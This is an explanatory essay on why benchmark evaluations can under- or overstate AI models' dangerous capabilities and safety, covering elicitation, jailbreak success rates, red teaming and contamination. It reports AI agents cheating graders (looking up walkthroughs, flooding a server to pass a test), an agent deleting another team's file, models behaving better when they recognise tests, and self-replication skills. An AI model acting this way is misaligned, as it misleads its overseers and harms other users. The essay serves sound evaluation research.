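# Why benchmark-based evaluations underestimate AI models' abilities and safety failures

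## What benchmarks measure and how a score can be wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run in the same way on many models. Some benchmarks contain math problems or programming tasks, and others contain requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. AI companies publish benchmark results when they release a model, and customers use them to compare products. Governments and safety researchers also use them to help answer the harder question of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

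Benchmarks produce two kinds of score. A *capability score* measures how well a model performs tasks, including dangerous ones. A *safety score* measures how reliably a model refuses or avoids harmful behaviour, and a higher score means a safer model. A model's capability doesn't determine its safety. It may know a great deal of virology and decline to discuss the dangerous part, or know very little and answer everything. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, separates the two in its guidance. Its technical report on capability assessment covers whether models can assist with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automate advanced cyberattacks or do AI research on their own, and it leaves out the testing of new safeguards.

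### How testers arrive at a capability score

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which applies public benchmarks to models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform combines the results into a risk index for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people in charge of it. The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones in it, but testers still produce such scores in the same way.

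To produce the cyberattack figures, a tester starts with the prompts. WMDP-Cyber, one of the benchmarks on the platform, consists of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of cyberattacks. CyBench contains capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden string.

A score also applies to a model only at the settings tested. Many models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer, and this matters enough that Concordia AI includes the effort setting in the model's name. For example, it lists "GPT-5 (high)" as scoring 71.5 on a test of reading DNA and protein sequences, close to the human level of 79.

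For tasks with many steps, the tester also supplies a *scaffold*, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work through the task piece by piece. For example, a model needs a command line to capture a flag in a hacking challenge, and somebody has to write the code that connects the model to it.

A grader then marks each answer. For multiple-choice questions, the grader is a few lines of code, and for tasks with a hidden string, it checks whether the submitted string matches. Free text needs judgement, so testers usually have a second language model grade it with a written rubric, sometimes a separate one for each prompt. The score is the average of the marks.

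Each of those choices affects the score. In the year before Concordia AI's first report, the top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on WMDP-Cyber (knowledge questions), from 55.4 to 91.7 on CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit (exploiting software flaws), and from 25.0 to 40.0 on CyBench (capture-the-flag exercises). Although these scores were correct, a reader who saw only WMDP-Cyber would have concluded that models had nearly mastered cyberattacks, while one who saw only CyBench would have concluded that even the best model failed most of the time.

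Scores also vary by chance. On a benchmark of 40 independent tasks, a score of 40% has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 40), or nearly 8 percentage points, so two models several points apart may be equally good. Adding tasks or repeating runs reduces this error, but not the errors that matter more for safety, which come from what the testers asked the model to do and how much help they gave it.

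*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They can give it a command line, a programming environment or internet access, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. They can also put it inside an agent scaffold, or have several copies of it criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the ability a test measured and the ability better elicitation would show.

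A model therefore has no single level of ability for a benchmark to measure, because its performance depends on the conditions in which it is used. Developers rely on this to improve their products. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting the model use more computing power while it answers. A test that allows little of that computing power underestimates what the model can do for a user who is willing to wait.

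### How testers arrive at a safety score

The simplest safety test sends a model harmful requests and counts the refusals. Concordia AI used two benchmarks of this kind for biology and got rather different results. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts, while 35% refused fewer than 50%. On SOSBench-Bio, only 15% of models refused more than 80%, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. The results differed because the benchmarks used different prompts, not because the models had become less safe.

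Counting refusals is also a crude way to measure safety. A model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score but be useless to a biologist, so some benchmarks include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones and separately count how often the model refuses them.

A harder test tries to get around the refusals. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker might wrap the request in a story, put it in code, or lead up to it over a long conversation. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that researchers keep finding new jailbreaks. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, so the attacks on a public list are the ones developers have had the most time to block.

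The usual result of such a test is an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack obtains a harmful result. The choice between attempts and requests can change the rate greatly. On Concordia AI's platform, the main jailbreak test is StrongREJECT, which covers 31 jailbreak methods and grades how much useful information comes back. Suppose a tester tries all 31 methods on each of 100 forbidden requests, for 3,100 attempts, and exactly one method works on each request. The attack success rate is then about 3% of attempts but 100% of requests, and the rate per request is the one that matters to an attacker who can try all 31 methods.

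On that test, where higher scores mean stronger safeguards, 40% of the models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families stayed above 80 throughout. The scores distinguish careful developers from careless ones fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular model is safe. A model could average 96.8 out of 100 across 31 methods and still fail against one of them every time.

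*Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs search for failures instead of running a fixed list of tests. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), people who attacked over several turns of conversation succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Automated single-turn attacks had reportedly succeeded less than 10% of the time against the same defences. Those defences are now old, so the 70% figure can't be used to estimate how vulnerable current models are. But the difference is too large to be noise, and readers could not have learned of it from the automated results alone.

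Loss of control is harder to test, because there is no obvious harmful request for the model to refuse. Concordia AI uses MASK, an honesty benchmark, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Four models scored above 80, and 30% of models scored below 50. How well a MASK score reflects the risk of loss of control is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A link between honesty and loss of control is plausible, but a high MASK score doesn't establish it.

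### From two scores to one index

Concordia AI's risk index rises with a model's capability score and falls as its safety score rises. Over the year before the first report, the highest index on record rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, had far higher capability scores than other models and about the same safety scores. Most of the models with the worst combinations of high capability and low safety were therefore reasoning models.

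According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the report for the first quarter of 2026 showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and by August 2026 the risk indices had risen severalfold. The August update came a few weeks after Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19. An index can jump because the models changed or because the measurement did, and the only way to tell is to run the older models through the newer version.

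All the figures from the first report come from fixed sets of questions or attacks, not from expert red teaming or *uplift studies*, which compare what people achieve with and without an AI model. Four models in that report outscored human experts at finding the faults in written laboratory protocols. This makes it more likely that a novice would get further with laboratory work using one of these models than without it, but the benchmark didn't measure that, as an uplift study would.

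### Four ways to be wrong

Either kind of score can come out too low or too high, which gives four possible errors.

| Error | One cause | Effect on how risky the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Ability understated | Testers give the model a plain prompt, few tools or little computing power | Less risky than it is |
| Ability overstated | The test is a simplified version of the real task | More risky than it is |
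| Safety understated | The grader counts vague or useless answers as harmful ones | More risky than it is |
| Safety overstated | The attacks in the test are weaker than those of a determined attacker | Less risky than it is |

RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there, shows how a benchmark can overstate a model's ability. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models are improving at several of these skills, but only in controlled, simplified environments, and the best models of late 2025 did better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at the later ones. Even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself outside the test, where other people own the computers and may notice the copying.

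Understating a model's ability and overstating its safety both make the model look less risky than it is, because risk depends on what a model can do and on how often its safeguards fail to stop it. Consider a toy risk index that multiplies a model's capability score by the fraction by which its safety score falls short of 100. A model with a measured capability of 50 and a measured safety of 80 gets 50 × 0.20 = 10. If better elicitation would have raised its capability score to 70, the index should have been 14. If a serious attacker would have lowered its safety score to 40, the index should have been 30. The two errors multiply, so with both the index should have been 70 × 0.60 = 42, more than four times the published figure.

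Errors that push the index in opposite directions can cancel. A measured capability of 70 and a measured safety of 80 give an index of 14, and so do a true capability of 35 and a true safety of 60. The index can therefore be right by accident, and a reader couldn't tell from the index alone.

Errors that make a model look harmless matter most when a developer's case for releasing the model depends on its being too weak to cause a catastrophe. miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, calls such a case an inability argument and gives an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It was about 2 hours 40 minutes, well short of what METR thought a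 model would need to carry out AI research on its own or to replicate itself out of control. An inability argument depends on how well the evaluators elicited the model's abilities. It also weakens as models improve, and time horizons have grown quickly.

Whether a score is wrong depends on whose use of the model it is meant to predict. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A score from a test with a plain prompt and no tools may be a fair estimate of what a careless amateur would get from the model, but it is too low as an estimate of the most a well-funded group could do.

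### The evaluation gap

Today's evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate how AI will perform in the real world, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarized in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. This problem is called the *evaluation gap*. The article says it can arise because models produce inflated test results or because test conditions differ materially from those outside the test. The evaluation gap is broader than the elicitation gap, which concerns only the ability that better elicitation would have brought out.

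Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. These two behaviours can bias scores in different ways. A model that finds a loophole in a programming test gets credit for work it didn't do, so its score overstates its ability. A model that recognises a safety test and behaves better during it looks safer than it is.

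People who agree that the gap exists disagree about its usual direction and what to do about it. Some think a benchmark score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that safety scores make models look safer than they are, because someone with more time and better tools will get more out of a model than the testers did. Others think benchmarks tend to overstate both ability and danger, because tidy tasks are easier than real work and graders mistake harmless answers for harmful ones. Still others think standard benchmarks should remain the common measure despite their errors, because outsiders have no other way to compare many models on equal terms and follow them over time.

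## The view that a benchmark score is only a lower bound

Some researchers at the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, treat a benchmark score as a lower bound. So do security researchers such as Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who spent years breaking image classifiers before language models became the main target. Their argument starts with a logical point about search that applies to any model and any benchmark.

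### The search argument

If a model solves a task, testers know it can, but if it fails, they know only that the prompts, tools and computing budget they tried didn't work. Programmers have long accepted the same limit in software tests, which can reveal a bug but can't prove that there are none.

Suppose that testers try a set T of methods on a task, where a method is a particular combination of prompt, scaffold, computing budget and any extra training. Write s(m) for the model's true success rate with method m. The measured ability is the highest s(m) in T. What the model could do for people with a larger set A of methods is the highest s(m) in A. Every method in T is also in A, so

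max of s(m) over T ≤ max of s(m) over A.

Trying another method can raise the lower bound or leave it unchanged, but can't reduce it. Many benchmark results come from a single method, so the bound is often based on one score.

Noise can make the inequality fail, because testers see estimates of s(m) and not the true rates. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on a benchmark of 40 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 40%. If chance affects each prompt's score independently, the best of the 20 scores will average about 54%, and a tester who reports it overstates the model's ability. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Scoring errors can also make the inequality fail, for instance when a grader accepts wrong answers.

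The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, regard a success as conclusive evidence of the ability it demonstrates. But they point out that a score of 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions predicts a similar score only on other questions from that set. A model may do better or worse at real attacks, which aren't drawn from the set.

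The same argument applies to safety failures. A model's vulnerability is the highest probability of a harmful result across all the inputs an attacker could send. Testers see only the highest probability among the inputs they tried, so the vulnerability they measure is a lower bound. A safety score based on it is therefore an upper bound on how safe the model is against an attacker who can choose any input.

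This way of thinking about safety comes from research on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture slightly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal, because a defence works only if *no* attack gets past it. One measure they give is

the average over images x of [the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within distance ε of x],

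where f is the classifier, y is the correct label, L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ε limits how much the attacker may change the picture. An ordinary benchmark leaves out the maximum and averages L over unaltered pictures. A few hundred samples are often enough to estimate that average, but sampling is a hopeless way to find a maximum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while an attacker who hunts for the failure may find it.

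The worst failures are harder to find in language models than in image classifiers. With images, a program can calculate how to change each pixel to make the classifier's answer worse, and such programs found worse failures than people did. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why this works poorly on text. There is no agreed formula for harm to maximise, words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and attackers may send any text, so there is no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an image may be changed. Automated search therefore does little better than random guessing, and human attackers still found the worst inputs. A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks is easy to run, but it may leave out the ones a person would think of.

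In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They used such attacks to get past 12 published defences.

### Repeated attempts and clean results

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A benchmark that allows one attempt makes the model look nearly useless to a criminal, but a criminal can run it 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. At $2 an attempt, all 50 cost $100.

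The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same 5% chance of success. An average score of 5% on a benchmark of 100 tasks doesn't guarantee either. With 50 attempts at each task, a model with a 5% chance on every task will solve about 92 of them, while a model that always solves the same five tasks and never solves the other 95 will still solve only five. Testers have to run each task many times to tell these two models apart. A model may also misread the instructions in the same way on every attempt, in which case more attempts won't help.

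The criminal must also be able to recognise a success. A captured flag is easy to check, but a novice who asks for 50 recipes for a chemical weapon and can't tell which one is right has gained much less. However, someone who learns from each failure and changes the prompt can do better than someone who retries the same prompt 50 times.

Suppose that a model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a safety test. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The testers can give 0.6% as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. When a test finds no failures, this limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. A failure rate of 0.6% would still mean 6,000 failures in a million similar requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about 3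 million requests without a failure.

Even the 0.6% limit holds only if the test requests are independent and later requests resemble them. If the 500 prompts are really 50 requests, each worded in ten ways, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the test amounts to 50 trials and the limit rises to about 6%. The calculation gives no limit when an attacker chooses the requests. The attacker looks for one input that works and then reuses it, so a failure that is very rare among ordinary requests can become routine.

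For ordinary use, testers can do better than the rule of three. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces a given harmful behaviour, instead of just recording whether it did. This matters because a query that gets a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries would pass almost any pass-or-fail test. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries. This is an advance for developers who want to predict failures across a billion ordinary requests, but it helps less against someone who invents a kind of request that the sample didn't contain.

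### Abilities found after release

The inequality shows that a score can be too low, but it doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be zero. So the argument also relies on several past cases in which researchers found large, previously unnoticed abilities in existing models.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM model eight worked examples that showed the reasoning before the answer. These examples were enough for PaLM to get the best result then recorded on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) and used a second model to check its answers.

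Soon afterwards, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples weren't necessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. A tester who had used only the plain prompt would have seen the same model do badly at arithmetic, with no sign that it could do better.

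Smaller choices, such as the phrase used to draw out the model's final answer, also affected scores. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same model scored 12.7% with one such phrase and 54.3% with another, both without the step-by-step sentence. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% can't have measured what the model knew. The step-by-step sentence didn't help on every test. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. The search argument still holds, because a user can always go back to the plain prompt, but testers can't rely on one technique for every task.

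Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so the sentence would add little today. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) uses the term *capability overhang* for the general problem of models having abilities that researchers haven't noticed.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such techniques on a common scale by asking how much more computing power a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C does as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and math. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to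 train, so the gain was more than 20.

Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey had gains above 5, and many were above 20. These gains applied to particular benchmarks, so a gain of 20 in math didn't make a model 20 times better in general. Some techniques were expensive to run. Having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions to a math problem gave a gain of more than 26, but made each answer about 200 times as costly. But fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the computing power for GPT-4's training at around $50 million, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Far more organisations could afford to improve such a model than to train one.

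According to Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Buffer overflows are flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. When Project Naptime put the same model in a better scaffold, the model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The 5% score had greatly understated what the model could do for an attacker with good software.

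These cases show that large gaps have occurred, but they don't show that such gaps are typical. Researchers rarely publish techniques that improve nothing, so a survey of published techniques will overstate the average benefit of elicitation. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Barnett and Thiergart also note that the same model's score improved steadily on other benchmarks, without a sudden jump.

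### Can anything refute the view?

Critics object that no test result could disprove the claim that some untried method might work, which makes it a poor basis for decisions. If a model fails after a week of testing, it might have succeeded after a month, and if it fails after a month, it might have succeeded after a year.

I think the objection succeeds against the unlimited version of the claim, but few people need that version.

 

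A risk assessment concerns particular people with particular means. Carlini and colleagues require anyone who proposes a defence to state a *threat model*, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, because without one the claim that the defence is secure is either untestable or trivially false. Claims about what a model can't do can be made testable in the same way. Nobody can test the claim that no method will ever get a model to write a working exploit, but a skilled programmer could refute the claim that a skilled programmer with $10,000 and a month can't get it to do so.

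Within such limits, testers can measure whether results are still rising with effort. If they double the effort three times and the score rises from 20% to 29%, 38% and 47%, the model can clearly score higher than 47%. If the scores are 38%, 44%, 46% and 46%, more of the same effort probably won't add much. The AI Security Institute similarly hopes to use elicitation experiments as an inexpensive way to forecast abilities. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to token budgets, which limit how much text a model may read and write on a task.

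A flat curve can mislead, because a score that has stopped improving with one kind of effort may still improve with another. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues also tried giving text-davinci-002 solved problems without the reasoning. The model got 33.7% on MultiArith with two examples and 33.8% with eight, so a tester would have had good reason to think that it had reached its limit. With the step-by-step sentence and no examples, it got 78.7%.

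Another reply is to test how well the search finds flaws. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a deliberately vulnerable version of a defence and running the original attack on it. If the attack fails to break this version, its failure against the real defence is very weak evidence that the defence is robust. Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

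When a model fails a test, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability, and the strength of the evidence depends on how good the testers' methods are. Suppose testers initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their methods would reveal the ability 90% of the time when it exists, a failed search lowers that probability to about 9%. If their methods would reveal it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. A failure after a plain prompt and one attempt is close to the second case, so it is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

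People who share the view disagree about whether better testing can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think it can't, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as it could be. They accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse by people less able to draw out the model's abilities, for instance if the testers can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training and the attackers can't. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* looks for conditions under which testing does give an upper limit, and notes that they are hard to meet once a model is openly released and the whole research community can work on it.

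Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, want developers to publish capability results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of ability thought to be dangerous. The size of the buffer should depend on how much measured ability usually rises with better elicitation, which we can't determine from the search argument.

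## The view that benchmark results overstate ability and danger

The safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggest makes sense if measured abilities tend to be too low. Some researchers think the opposite error is often larger, and that benchmarks overstate both ability and danger. The evidence that benchmarks overstate ability is stronger than the evidence that they overstate danger.

### Tasks that a program can grade

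Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They think progress on benchmarks is real, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they object that most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use easily verified tasks, while much of research is open-ended.

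Kapoor and colleagues are using CRUX, a series of evaluations on long, messy tasks, to measure the difference. In the first results, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. Reviewers also reject plenty of human papers, so the rejections show that the agents' work wasn't publishable, but not how far short it fell. The team plans to repeat the evaluations with better models and scaffolds, which suggests that they don't regard the first results as the limit of what agents can do.

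Benchmark designers came to favour checkable tasks because a program can mark thousands of answers overnight. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that human experts can do in several hours and whose answers are easy to grade. But a task that is easy to grade is also easy to train on, because a developer can reward the model automatically for each right answer. Such tasks are also easier during the test, since the model can often check and improve its own attempts. Benchmarks therefore draw most of their tasks from the kind of work on which models have improved fastest.

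Epoch AI's remedy is to have people judge AI work wherever they already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the contestants. Human judging costs much more than running a program to grade the work.

The complaint about checkable tasks reflects a doubt about construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and found that benchmarks often define their key concepts poorly. If a benchmark's makers haven't clearly defined "reasoning", it's hard to say what a score of 80% means.

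Psychologists have long had the same trouble with intelligence, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows their methods. An ability can't be measured directly, as height can, so researchers have to infer it from several imperfect indicators. Two benchmarks of mathematical skill should roughly agree about which models are good at math (*convergent validity*), and a math benchmark shouldn't track some unrelated skill just as closely (*discriminant validity*). The simplest model of this treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden abilities plus an error:

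score on benchmark j = λ_j1 f_1 + … + λ_jk f_k + e_j,

where f_1 to f_k are the hidden abilities, the λs are the weights that benchmark j gives them, and e_j is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark. The method needs more benchmarks than abilities. With only one benchmark, nobody can tell whether a model's score rose because its ability f rose or because it got better at that benchmark's peculiarities, e.

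Poor construct validity can make scores too low as well as too high, because a badly designed test can miss an ability that a model has. The argument that scores are too high therefore also depends on the premise that developers train models on the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

The problem is older than language models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Trials in laboratories and workplaces directly test whether a language model's scores carry over to practice.

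### Memorised and leaked answers

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. If a model can solve 60% of new questions of a certain kind and has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark made up of such questions, it will score about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. On a fresh set of equally difficult questions, it would score about 60%. Comparing the two scores is the most direct way to detect contamination.

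A model with internet access can look up answers during a test without having memorised them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this *solution contamination*, and in late 2025 it searched its own logs for examples. On CyBench, the set of capture-the-flag exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had downloaded walkthroughs that human competitors posted after the original contests. Another CyBench answer was in a configuration file that the agents could read. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix old bugs in public software, o3 had looked up the current version of the code, where the bug was already fixed.

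Cutting off internet access stops models from downloading answers, but not from using memorised ones. Private questions prevent both as long as they stay private. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise used by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its AILuminate safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, some in a public practice set and the rest in a private official test.

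### Models that cheat the grader

A grading program checks a proxy for success, which an agent may be able to produce without doing the task. On one CVE-Bench task, an agent was supposed to exploit a known software flaw to make a server stop responding. CAISI found that GPT-4o had instead overwhelmed the server with endless random data. Because the server had stopped responding, the grader gave full credit.

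*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, which includes looking up answers. The definition does not assume any intent to deceive. Every model the institute tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time.

Estimates of how much cheating inflates scores vary widely. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found far more in *Every Model Cheats*. They ran 22 models on 23 CyBench tasks, gave them web search, and didn't forbid looking up solutions. A language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers then audited the transcripts. Of 210 passes, 78 involved cheating, and excluding those lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. GPT-5.4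 passed ten tasks, but only two without cheating.

The same experiment suggests that the models could have solved some of the tasks behind the 15-point difference without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 at first passed 19 of 23 tasks but cheated on 11 of those. After an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20 and cheated on none. If the testers had marked its cheated passes as failures, they would have credited it with 8 tasks when it could do at least 20. When a stricter instruction warned all 22 models that cheating meant automatic failure, they solved 34.4% of the tasks cleanly. By that measure, the original pass rate was about 7 points too high rather than 15.

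Even the clean solves may overstate the models' ability. The tasks came from contests held between 2022 and 2024, so the models may have memorised walkthroughs, and a transcript audit can detect only an agent's search for a walkthrough.

Cheating can also leave testers without a usable result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it followed its usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures and got a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, over twenty times as long. R&D World reports that discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

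Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates at the high end as 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

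The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

These rates don't measure how many points cheating adds on other benchmarks, because that depends on how many loopholes each benchmark has. But they show why cheating can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models can each solve 40 of 100 tasks without cheating. If one never cheats and the other passes half of the remaining 60 by cheating, they score 40 and 70.

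### Choosing the best of several noisy runs

Testers who report the best of several noisy scores inflate the result without any help from the model. Suppose they try ten set-ups, each a different combination of prompt and scaffold, on a benchmark of 100 questions, and every set-up would truly score 50% in the long run. The standard error of each score is 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best set-up will appear to score

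50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 58%.

All 8 extra points are due to luck. With 100 set-ups, the best score would average about 62.5%. A longer benchmark greatly reduces this inflation. With ten set-ups and 1,000 questions, the best score would average only about 52.4%.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, all ten set-ups are usually tested on the same questions, so an unusually hard batch lowers every score. Such shared errors don't help one set-up beat the others. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best score would average about 55.4%.

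Testers can correct this by reporting the winner's score on a *held-out test set*, questions they don't use until they have chosen a set-up. In this example, that score could still be 5 points off in either direction, but it would average 50% instead of being too high on average. If one set-up is better than the others, its advantage will also show up in the held-out score. But testers can use the held-out questions only once. If they dislike the result and test another set-up on the same questions, they are again choosing among noisy scores.

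None of this applies when a criminal runs a model 50 times and keeps the one exploit that works. The exploit is real even if the model produced it by luck.

### Useless answers counted as successful jailbreaks

Early jailbreak studies often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. But a model that doesn't refuse may still give the attacker nothing useful. It may agree to help and then stop, or write a page that a chemist would find too vague to use.

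StrongREJECT (2024) was designed to fix this. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), it uses a language model to score each answer from 0 to 1, and irrelevant or non-specific answers get 0, the same score as a refusal. Warnings and disclaimers don't affect the score, so a working recipe with a safety notice still counts as harmful.

A grader may not follow such a rule even when its instructions include it. *HarmMetric Eval* tested graders on empty agreements, such as a promise of a step-by-step guide with no guide after it. The grader from JailbreakBench, another set of jailbreak tests, was instructed to treat these as harmless but gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1.

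A grader's false alarms distort results most for the safest models. Suppose that 10 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful, and the grader catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will report about 60 harmful answers, six times the true number. If 500 of the answers were harmful, the same grader would report 525, only 5% above the true number. So as models become safer, grading errors may make up more of the reported attack success rate.

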